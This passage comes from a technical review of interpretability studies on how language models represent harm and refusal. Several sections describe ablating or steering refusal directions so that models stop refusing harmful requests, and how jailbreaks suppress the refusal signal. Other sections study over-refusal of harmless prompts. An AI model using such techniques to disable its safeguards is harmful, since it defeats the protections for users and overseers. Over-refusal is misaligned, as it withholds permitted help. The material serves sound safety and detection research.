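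When Gemma replied about yoga, the direction may have made it treat yoga as harmful, or may have made it start a refusal and then write a plausible reason for it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger.

### Harm, refusal or both

The contrast between harmful and harmless instructions cannot settle this, because the two sets differ in both respects. Suppose a harmful request adds a vector *h* to the activation, and a coming refusal adds a vector *r*:

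| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | *h* + *r* | *h* |
| Harmless request | *r* | 0 |

Subtracting the model's activations on harmless requests it answers from those on harmful requests it refuses gives *h* + *r*, where *h* is the feature for recognizing harm and *r* is the feature for refusal. To separate the two, researchers also need cases where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

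Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four cells in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers. They chose these positions because refusal often seemed to depend on the markers.

At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. A model that wrongly refuses the question about Casaubon would therefore represent it as harmless at the end of the question and as something to refuse a few tokens later.

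Zhao and colleagues themselves raise an objection to this reading. The later position might also represent harm, but inaccurately. The model would then refuse the Casaubon question because, by that position, it wrongly represented the question as harmful. The groupings alone cannot rule this out.

The earlier position has a different problem, which is that a harm direction computed there can reflect which token ends the instruction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed this direction at the last token of the instruction in 75 pretraining runs, and in 71 of them the identity of that token explained the readings along it. If the harmful requests in a dataset often lack a final full stop, for example, a difference of means will include that difference in punctuation. Harmful requests that a model answers may come from the same collections as those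 it refuses and share their punctuation, so the two kinds could group together even if the model did not recognise the harm. Comparing only requests with the same last token would remove this confound.

### What steering each direction changed

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. One property could have a different direction at each of these token positions, so the low cosine is weak evidence that harm and refusal are separate, and steering gives better evidence.

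Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues described a user's request, asked the model whether it could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their slides illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
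| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

The harm direction made models refuse in the first experiment and say "Certainly" in the second. The simplest explanation is that the direction changes whether the model treats the request as harmful. A direction that only promoted the words of a refusal, or only encoded punctuation, could not produce both results.

The refusal direction did not make the cake seem harmful. With the bomb, it even produced "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. But "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it, so the direction may promote negative replies in general. Zhao and colleagues say it represents surface-level refusal characteristics. Asking the model to reply "A" or "B" would help show whether the direction makes it decline to answer or only say no.

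Harm and refusal are therefore separable in only one direction. Raising the harm signal produces refusals, but raising the refusal signal leaves the judgement of harm largely unchanged. The toy model of knowledge and refusal, in which a later layer computes one signal from the other, has the same asymmetry.

### Using the harm signal as a detector

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, its activations might reveal harmful requests that it fails to refuse. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, can test this. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but that the harm signal stayed high for some types. Arditi and colleagues had earlier seen the refusal signal drop in Qwen 1.8B, though they examined only one string of characters that stopped the model from refusing. The string drew attention away from the harmful instruction,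 and the refusal signal fell to about its level on harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether the activation at the end of an instruction is closer to the activations for harmful requests or for harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The two were comparable overall. One of Latent Guard's best categories was persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, where it was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. The harm signal also changed little after further training that taught the models to accept harmful instructions.

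*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that uses the harm reading at every layer instead of just one. A classifier with only 288 parameters examines how the reading changes from layer to layer. Using activations from OLMo2-7B, it averaged an F1 score of 89.3 on eight test sets. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, and 100 is perfect.) On jailbreaks it scored 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best separate guard model.

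These detectors may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. A study of OLMo models, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, also found that subcategories of harm do not share a single direction. According to the study, high scores on data similar to the training data can mislead, because a direction may rely on vocabulary or sentence structure.

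Researchers can also use the finding to train models to refuse more reliably when they recognise harm. *HARC* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a model to couple the two directions while it reads the prompt and while it writes the reply.

### Cones of refusal directions

Even if refusal is distinct from harm, it may have more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models by optimisation, adjusting a vector step by step instead of subtracting averages. A direction had to meet two conditions:

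- Adding more of it makes refusal more probable.
- Removing it stops the model refusing harmful requests but leaves its replies to harmless ones as they were.

They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and measured the effect of removing each. Removing the weakest directions had less effect as the number of dimensions grew, but the effect declined more slowly in the larger Qwen2.5 models, possibly because a larger model's activations have room for more distinct directions.

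Perpendicular directions can still interact, so the researchers also searched for representationally independent ones by penalising any effect that ablating one direction had on the other. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that barely affected the difference of means, and vice versa. They then looked for more directions that were independent of all the earlier ones and found several, though each tended to influence refusal less than the one before.

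Ablating several independent directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, but combining differences of means from different layers did not. This suggests that the independent directions each contribute something to refusal, although their effects must combine in some later step, since each affects whether the model refuses.

The search finds directions that can control refusal, but the model may rarely use some of them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that optimised text in the prompt can change how strongly the model represents one of the independent directions, though ordinary prompts might not. They also trained all the directions to reproduce the same target replies, which came from steering with the difference of means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

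### Refusals for different reasons

Harm is only one reason to decline a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of prompts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety or policy, such as crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests beyond the model's abilities, such as those that treat it as if it had a body, and two covered requests that were incomplete or had no definite answer. The last category came from XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

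For each category, they computed a direction as the difference of means between prompts the model should decline and harmless ones. In Gemma, the directions formed two groups. The cosine between the directions for crime and hate speech was 0.92, and between those for incomplete and unsupported requests it was 0.63, but between those for the main safety category and incomplete requests it was only 0.13. Sampling noise cannot explain the low values, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95.

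The middling values are harder to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average activations for two categories and *b* the average for the harmless pool, all measured from a common centre. If the three are perpendicular and equally long,

$$\cos(m_1 - b,\; m_2 - b) = \frac{\lVert b \rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert b \rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert b \rVert} = 0.5$$

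Many of the cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6, which the shared pool alone could produce. XSTest avoids this problem because it has its own harmless prompts. Its direction had a cosine of 0.72 with crime and −0.06 with incomplete requests, which supports the division into two groups.

#### Refusals of harmless prompts

Joad and colleagues also compared the four combinations of harm and refusal. In Gemma, one direction ran from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones, the contrast that Arditi and colleagues used. Another ran from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless ones. The cosine between the two was about 0.10. In the table of *h* and *r*, the first direction is *h* + *r* and the second is *r*, so their cosine would be 0.71 if *h* and *r* were perpendicular and equally long.

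A single refusal vector *r* added to a single harm vector *h* cannot produce the measured cosines. The low value alone could be explained if *h* were about ten times as long as *r*, so that the usual "refusal direction" consisted mostly of harm. But the direction between refused and answered harmful prompts should also equal *r*, so its cosine with the usual direction would then be 0.10 too. It was 0.47, and its cosine with the direction from harmless prompts was only 0.28. The model may refuse harmless prompts for different reasons than harmful ones.

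The figure of 0.10 also depends on the prompts. Joad and colleagues computed the direction for refused harmless prompts from two different collections, and the two versions had a cosine of about 0.15. The cosine between the two contrasts was 0.39 instead of 0.10 with a reference built from XSTest. The result is good evidence that over-refusal is not simply an effect of the usual refusal direction, but it does not reliably measure the angle between harm and refusal.

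#### One control with several styles

Although the categories have different directions, steering with them had similar effects. In Gemma, stronger steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, until the model refused nearly everything. For six of the directions, including those for crime, hate speech and unsupported requests, one of the tested strengths made the model refuse about two-thirds of harmless prompts and 95% to 100% of harmful ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act like one control knob. However, Gemma already refused at least 89% of the harmful prompts at the weakest setting, which left little room for the directions to differ.

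The directions did differ in the kind of refusal they produced. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. The one for unsupported requests made it explain that it had no body. A language model sorted 25 replies for each direction by the reason given:

| Direction from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
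|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that humanise the model | inability, 100% | safety, 48% | safety, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | unclear request, 76% | unclear request, 60% | no refusal, 60% |
| Unsupported requests | inability, 100% | unclear request, 40% | inability, 84% |
| Main safety category | safety, 100% | safety, 80% | safety, 100% |

The pattern is clearest in Gemma. In Llama, steering along the direction for humanising requests most often produced an appeal to safety, perhaps because the model could still recognise that the test prompts were harmful.

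Ablation also affected the categories differently. After the researchers removed a safety direction from Gemma, it still refused at most 15% of the safety prompts it had previously refused. For the four categories of impossible or unclear requests, it still refused 34% to 45%. So although adding any of the directions can make a model refuse, different kinds of refusal depend on different directions.

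Joad and colleagues explain the common effect with sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 of 16,384. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. They interpret these as a shared core, with each category adding a few features of its own. Lists this long probably include many features that were active almost equally often on both sets of prompts, which could inflate the overlap. More convincingly, steering with only ten top features per category also raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had much weaker effects.

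### When reasoning models settle on refusal

A chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to start either refusing or complying from its first token. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies, so whether it refuses could be determined at any point in that text. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain, and scored how far each reply complied.

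In all four models, replies from the same chain of thought varied less than replies from different ones. They would have varied equally if the decision came before the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected prompts for which whether the model refused or complied depended strongly on its reasoning. They cut each chain of thought after successive sentences and let the model continue ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead consistently to refusal and the other consistently to compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a second model trained to imitate the same larger model.

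GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually than the smaller model. Its developers had explicitly trained it to reason about safety policies, whereas the smaller model may have learned to produce such reasoning without relying on it much. The two also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show whether training caused the difference. The researchers chose prompts where reasoning mattered, so the results provide little evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

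Steering along a difference of means also affected refusal in these models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, investigated why in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept its original chain of thought, it still refused most harmful requests. Steering had more effect without that text, which suggests that the written reasoning can restore a refusal after an intervention on the activations. The reasoning also affected refusal without steering, since the unsteered model refused only about half of the requests when given reasoning it had written under steering.

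Refusal in this model is therefore partly stored in words the model has already written and rereads at each step. A probe or an ablation at a single token position can miss that part. Refusals are also harder to count in such models. In a check of 50 replies, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of the refusals that people identified.

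## Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

A model may begin its reply with "I'm sorry" both when it can't name the author of *The Salt Ledgers of Quellmouth* and when it refuses to forge a letter by George Eliot. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction only from harmful and harmless requests, so their work doesn't show whether refusals from ignorance depend on the same direction. If they do, training a model to stop declining questions it can answer may also make it more willing to help with forgery.

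Three studies from 2026 measured the angle between the two directions. The cosines they report range from about −0.04 to 0.79.

### Three measurements of the same angle

In *Two Refusals or One?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Aaliyan computed the directions for safety refusal and knowledge refusal in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B as differences of means. Their cosine averaged 0.049 across all layers and never exceeded 0.183. In a smaller test on Qwen3-8B, it was −0.04 at the top layer for safety refusal. Aaliyan then ablated Llama's safety direction at various strengths and layers. In the setting with the largest effect, the model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%, while its refusals of questions it couldn't answer went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

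The reverse test, ablating the knowledge direction, is less informative about whether safety refusals depend on that direction, because the ablation had only a weak effect even on knowledge refusals. A linear probe on the knowledge prompts was 100% accurate on held-out examples, so the activations contain the distinction. But the direction Aaliyan found may not be the one the model uses when it refuses. If so, its low cosine with the safety direction is weak evidence about how the two mechanisms are related.

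Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tried to make the two kinds of refusal as comparable as possible. They wrote sets of four questions that share a topic and most of their wording. In their worked example, each question asks how to find a phone number:

| | Model should decline | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | a character in a novel | the Library of Congress |
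| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | the building's management office |

They used post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each further trained to refuse for both reasons. They kept the 213 sets for which all six models declined both questions on the left and answered both on the right. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activation at the last prompt token of the control from that of the declined question, then averaged the differences over the sets to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. For two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

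Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also used matched pairs, but with separate templates for each kind of refusal. A knowledge pair might contain the questions of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. A safety pair might contain requests for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and one on drafting a weekly meal plan. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.19. This is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in 2,560 dimensions, but the two directions are still 79 degrees apart.

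### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues found that probes trained on safety refusals worked better on knowledge refusals than probes trained on knowledge refusals did on safety refusals, although one might expect similar directions to allow transfer both ways. Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals and their controls. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

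The proposed explanation is that a model first commits to refusing, using a component shared by both kinds of refusal. Later layers then add the reason, which is either missing knowledge or a rule against helping. Safety refusals depend mostly on the shared component, so a probe trained on them also detects knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals partly learns something that safety refusals lack, because knowledge refusals depend more on the later layers.

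Three results support this account:

- The direction halfway between the two, read as token scores at the final layer, promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the two directions separates "presently" and "Based" on the knowledge side from "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.
- The part specific to knowledge refusals stays near zero through most of the network, then separates the two kinds sharply in the last layers.
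- When the researchers steered with only the part specific to one kind, the reason in the refusal changed to match. Joad and colleagues had likewise found that directions from different categories of refusal change the reason a model gives.

Some of the other figures add less than they seem to. Son and colleagues report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the halfway direction, and they take this as a sign that the shared part dominates. But for two vectors of length one with cosine *c*, that component is always

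$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which is 0.92 for *c* = 0.70 and 0.95 for *c* = 0.79. The figures therefore restate the cosine, and even two perpendicular directions would have a component of 0.71.

The method also partly guarantees the late separation. Subtracting the mean of the two directions, *k* and *s*, from each leaves (*k* − *s*)/2 and (*s* − *k*)/2. These are exact opposites, so the two kinds of refusal had to separate at the final layer, where the researchers defined their reference direction. The finding is that they separate so late. When the researchers repeated the analysis with reference directions from other layers, the separation remained concentrated towards the end for a range of them.

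A simpler possible explanation for the uneven transfer between probes is that many of the knowledge questions contain a made-up name, while the safety questions do not. A probe trained on knowledge refusals could learn to detect unfamiliar names and then fail on safety refusals, whereas a probe trained on safety refusals has no such shortcut. This would also explain why probes were more accurate within the knowledge questions (95% to 96%) than within the safety questions (82% to 86%). The uneven transfer appears from the early layers, long before the stage that is supposed to specify the reason for refusing, and Ferrando and colleagues' features for known and unknown names also develop early.

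A model can't commit to a refusal until it has detected a harmful request or an unfamiliar name. In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognition of a name comes before the refusal and suppresses it. "Specify" is therefore best understood as the stage where the reason for refusing affects the reply's wording, after an earlier stage has used that reason to decide whether to refuse.

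### Why the cosines differ

None of the three studies ran another's prompts through its own procedure, so any explanation of the conflict is an inference from their methods. The main candidates are the models, the layers, the selection of prompts and the shared templates.

Son and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.71 in the post-trained Gemma 2 9B and Aaliyan measured 0.12 in the same model, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

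The choice of layer explains little of the largest gap. Son and colleagues report the layer with the highest cosine, which would make their figures higher than an average across layers. But Aaliyan searched every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found no cosine above 0.183. The choice of layer may matter more for Itai and colleagues, who compared the knowledge direction at layer 19 with the safety direction at layer 17, the layers where steering had the largest effect. A direction can change from layer to layer, so comparing directions from different layers may understate their overlap.

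The choice of questions could matter because Son and colleagues kept only questions that every model declined and controls that every model answered. Their differences, taken just before the model writes its first word, therefore contain the refusal itself. If a model answers some of the questions it should decline, the refusal contributes less to the average.

This dilution is probably small in Aaliyan's case. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared refusal part and its own part of length one, and the two directions' own parts are perpendicular. A cosine of 0.75 then requires a shared part of length about 1.7. Aaliyan's model declined 82% of the knowledge prompts and 98% of the harmful ones. Multiplying the shared part by 0.82 in the knowledge direction and 0.98 in the harm direction lowers the cosine only to about 0.70, assuming the model answered nearly all the controls and the rates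 were similar for the prompts used to compute the directions.

The shared templates are the most likely cause. In the phone-number example, both declined questions ask about a person and both controls ask about an institution. The change from institution to person is therefore part of both directions, and it would raise their cosine even if the two kinds of refusal were unrelated. By the same calculation, it would only have to be about 1.7 times as strong as the part specific to each kind to produce the observed cosine.

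Son and colleagues concluded that templates did not explain their result, because activations on the two controls were more similar to each other than activations on the two declined questions were. But this check compares whole activations, while the confound is in the differences between them. In the example, the controls may be more alike because both are about institutions, and the change from institution to person would still affect both directions.

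Separate templates can cause the opposite error. Itai and colleagues' knowledge pairs swap a name in a question, while their safety pairs swap an action in an instruction. Any other changes these swaps introduce are likely to differ between the two kinds of pairs, which would pull the cosine towards zero. The true overlap could therefore be between 0.19 and 0.7.

#### Evidence from impossible problems

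Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, give direct evidence that topic and format can inflate such a cosine. They studied 11 post-trained models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. In each model, they computed a direction that separates these problems from similar answerable ones and compared it with a safety refusal direction.

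With full activations, the cosine averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case, close to the top of Son and colleagues' range. Du and Hu then removed the 100 main axes along which activations on answerable problems vary, which they say reflect topic, format and sentence structure. The average cosine fell to about 0.09 or 0.10, depending on whether they removed the axes from one direction or both. On average, those axes accounted for about 81% of the original cosine.

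This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Son and colleagues' data. Removing 100 axes might also remove a real refusal signal if answerable problems vary along it. The direction marks impossible problems rather than refusals, since the four models whose replies Du and Hu checked for refusals almost never gave a plain one.

Du and Hu partly addressed the second problem by comparing the models' behaviour within the set of impossible problems. They compared cases where the model simply answered with cases where it indicated that something was wrong. The resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the direction for impossible problems, but only 0.08 with the direction for safety refusal. This favours Aaliyan's conclusion, although pointing out an error in a calculation differs from admitting ignorance of an author.

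#### A comparison that would decide it

Gemma 2 9B is a good model for settling the question because it produced both a high and a low cosine. Researchers could compare Son and colleagues' knowledge direction with a new safety direction, computed at the same layer and token position from unrelated harmful requests that Gemma refuses and unrelated harmless ones that it answers. This would remove only the shared templates from the comparison.

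If the cosine stayed near 0.7, the two kinds of refusal would share a large component, whereas a drop to about 0.1 would mean that the matched wording had produced most of the original similarity. Son and colleagues repeated their analysis on 125 examples derived from XSTest and found a cosine of 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B, but those examples were also matched.

### Steering one kind and changing the other

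Itai and colleagues' steering results seem to conflict with Aaliyan's, even though both studies found low cosines. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the knowledge direction changed how often the model made safety refusals, and vice versa. Steering along a direction for ambiguous questions affected knowledge refusals but not safety refusals. This matches the ambiguity direction's cosines, which were 0.16 with the knowledge direction and 0.09 with the safety direction.

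In one example, the model was asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. Without steering, it wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall a character of that name, and it expressed uncertainty. When the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it wrote in its reasoning that Trenton was one of the main characters, and it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. Steering changed what the model wrote about its own recall, as well as whether it declined.

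The difference between ablation and subtraction may reconcile this with Aaliyan's result. If the activation on a harmless question about a film contains almost none of the safety direction, ablation barely changes it and the model still declines. Subtraction can still move the activation far past where ordinary harmless questions lie. A strong shift along the safety direction might therefore stop a knowledge refusal even if the refusal doesn't depend on that direction.

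The small overlap between the directions may also be enough to explain why steering along the safety direction changes knowledge refusals. Itai and colleagues steered with vectors of length 16. Because the cosine between the directions is 0.19, steering that far along the safety direction also moves the activation 16 × 0.19, or about 3 units, along the knowledge direction. They saw noticeable effects from steering directly along the knowledge direction with lengths as small as 2 or 4. They could test whether the overlap is responsible by removing the part of the safety direction that lies along the knowledge direction and steering with the rest. If knowledge refusals still changed, the link would have to come from later layers, which can connect perpendicular directions.

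Random directions of the same length had no clear systematic effect, though this control was run only once. The cross-effects come from small models, mainly Qwen3-4B, and the model used as a judge classified each reply as a refusal or not but didn't assess the reply's quality.

Joad and colleagues' results in Gemma 2 9B lie between these two. Ablating a safety direction removed a larger share of the refusals to harmful requests than of the refusals to impossible or unclear ones. The impossible and unclear requests didn't include questions about unknown facts, so they are only an approximate guide to knowledge refusals.

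### Three directions that produce the same opening

Even within knowledge refusals, very different directions can have the same effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. Kazei then found a refusal direction in three ways:

- from a probe trained to separate coming refusals from coming wrong answers;
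- from a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on every refusal;
- by optimising a vector to make the first word of a refusal more probable.

The three directions were between 50 and 81 degrees apart (cosines of about 0.64 to 0.16). Kazei added each one once, in the last layer, just before the model began its reply. Each turned most wrong answers into openings typical of this model's refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The strength needed was no greater than the length of the activation.

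After an opening like "As of 2024", the model can still make up a fact instead of refusing. The table shows the results for the probe's direction on 30 questions of each type.

| Original reply | Push | Opened like a refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | towards refusal | 97% | 30% became refusals |
| Correct answer | towards refusal | 63% | 57% still correct |
| Refusal | away from refusal | 0% | 77% became wrong answers |
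| Correct answer | away from refusal | 0% | 93% still correct |

About a third of the wrong answers became full refusals. The share was about the same when Kazei left the activations alone and forced the model to begin with a typical opening. The directions therefore seem to act by selecting the first word, and the rest of the reply follows from it.

Pushing away from refusal left nearly all correct answers intact, so pushing along this direction can leave the facts behind them in place. Most of the refusals became wrong answers, so the push didn't uncover hidden facts. Pushing towards refusal, however, made the model lose more than 40% of its correct answers.

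Two of Kazei's directions produced the same opening words even though their cosine was only 0.16, close to the 0.19 that Itai and colleagues found between knowledge and safety refusals. A cosine that low is therefore not enough to show that two kinds of refusal use separate mechanisms. Refusals that start with the same word could still have different causes, and Kazei did not test whether any of these directions coincides with the one for safety refusals.

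Kazei repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B. Steering vectors no larger in norm than the activation turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. A much larger vector raised the share to 87%. Llama 3.2 3B declined so many questions that only 12 wrong answers were left to test.

#### Predicting refusals and errors from the prompt

Kazei also asked how much a probe on the activations detects beyond the wording of the question. The probe had to outperform the best of four classifiers that used only the prompt or labels attached to it. One used the prompt's words, and another used simple numerical features such as length. A third added the question's subject area, and the fourth added whether the question was well known, obscure or about events after the model's training data ended.

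In Qwen3-1.7B, very little of the signal for correctness remained. The probe was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier on questions about events before the cutoff, and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions alone. Both differences were within the normal variation between test runs.

The signal for refusal was stronger. Probes that predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly beat the best classifier by 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the margin of 2.2 points was again within normal variation. Some of this is expected, because the model's last layers must already encode the first word of the refusal.

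The correctness signal is much stronger in some small models than in others. On two other collections of trivia questions, the probe in Llama 3.2 3B beat the prompt classifiers by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 points in Qwen3-1.7B. Leaving out refusals reduced Llama's margins only to 21 and 18 points, so most of its signal concerns whether an attempted answer is right. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, had a margin of only 6 points on the first collection.

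All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model never declined obscure questions about earlier events, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to depend more on the date in the question than on whether it can answer correctly. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default, the reverse of the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "knowledge refusal direction" could therefore represent a recent date in one model and an unfamiliar name in another, which is another reason to expect its cosine with the safety refusal direction to differ between models.

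### Recognising an unanswerable question and answering it anyway

A model may also answer a question despite having a clear internal signal that it can't be answered. Du and Hu's direction separated impossible problems from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94 before the model had written anything. Yet models still gave answers to impossible problems, such as 0 for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined.

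The signal can affect the reply if it is strong enough. When Du and Hu steered four of the models along the direction, the models became more likely to indicate that an impossible problem was invalid, and steering the other way made them less likely to do so. In the mathematics and coding tests with the clearest effects, the share of replies that changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than with random directions. Du and Hu therefore describe the failure as a routing problem, in which the model has the information but its usual refusal mechanism doesn't use it. They caution that the model could have other ways of declining that they didn't measure.

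Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, separates this signal from confidence in an answer. Wagner tested five post-trained models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a collection of questions that includes some with no knowable answer. Each question fell into one of three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, or unanswerable.

Output confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it barely distinguished wrong answers from replies to unanswerable questions. A probe for answerability grouped answerable questions together, whether or not the model got them right, and separated them from unanswerable ones. The training labels could have caused this grouping, since they treat all answerable questions alike. Wagner therefore retrained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, and it still placed those questions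 much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones. A threshold on output confidence can catch some wrong answers and still let through confident replies to questions that have no answer.

The probe's high scores on SelfAware need a separate control because the dataset's two types of question come from different sources. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99, but a classifier given only the question's words reached 0.87. Wagner then tested the probe on real questions from an online forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Because both types of question come from the same forum, wording is less of a giveaway, and the word-only classifier reached only 0.59. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.73, while output confidence scored 0.53, little better than guessing.

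So some of the signal is internal, but much of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware comes from how its questions are written. Wagner also found a use for the remaining signal. A model instructed to check a question's assumptions challenged sound and false assumptions alike. When it received the instruction only if the probe detected a problem, the share of its challenges that were justified tripled.

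The gap between the signal and the reply is especially wide in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe at layer 15 separates SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two types. But the model declines only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones.

The strength of the signal doesn't explain which unanswerable questions the model declines. On average, the ones it answers lie further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than the ones it declines. Some of these answers may be reasonable, since many of the questions are subjective or hypothetical and invite discussion. The count also relies on a three-billion-parameter model to identify refusals. The refusals of answerable questions may be reasonable too, since Llama-3.1-8B answered only 42% of the answerable questions in Wagner's sample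 correctly. Its refusals might therefore depend on whether it recalls a particular fact, while the probe detects whether the question is of a kind that has an answer.

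## What training after pretraining changes in each of the four

During pretraining, a language model learns who wrote *Middlemarch*, but developers usually teach it to refuse to help with forgery afterwards. If knowledge and refusal are separable, this later training could change one without changing the other. Du and colleagues tested this for all four features by comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

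Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base, a fine-tuned and an instruct version. Other groups trained the fine-tuned versions from the same base models, so these are not earlier stages of the instruct versions. Differences between the two therefore also reflect different developers and data.

### Facts stay in the same places

Du and colleagues mapped where facts matter by giving a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and patching in activations from a true one, "The city of Paris is in France", one layer and token position at a time. They measured how far each patch moved the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE and averaged this over many pairs. They set the lower half of the range to zero and rescaled the upper half to run from 0.1 to 1.

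In Llama, the maps of the base and post-trained versions had correlations of about 0.98 to 0.998 on seven datasets. In Mistral, the correlations were at least 0.97 except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. The fine-tuned Mistral gave false statements of this kind an average 78% probability of being TRUE, so patching could not locate anything useful.

The high correlations partly reflect the method. Patching had a strong effect only at the subject, the object and the last token, and the scaling turned most other entries into zeros. Any two models that can do the task would probably share many of those zeros, so a map from an unrelated model would give a useful baseline. Despite the high correlations, individual entries differed by up to 0.5.

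One of the datasets consisted of facts from the fine-tuning data, and its maps were just as similar. But the base models had almost certainly learned these facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in pretraining, so the result does not show where a model stores a fact it first learns in fine-tuning.

Du and colleagues also patched activations between the base and post-trained versions of a model. Patching from base to post-trained usually worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones.

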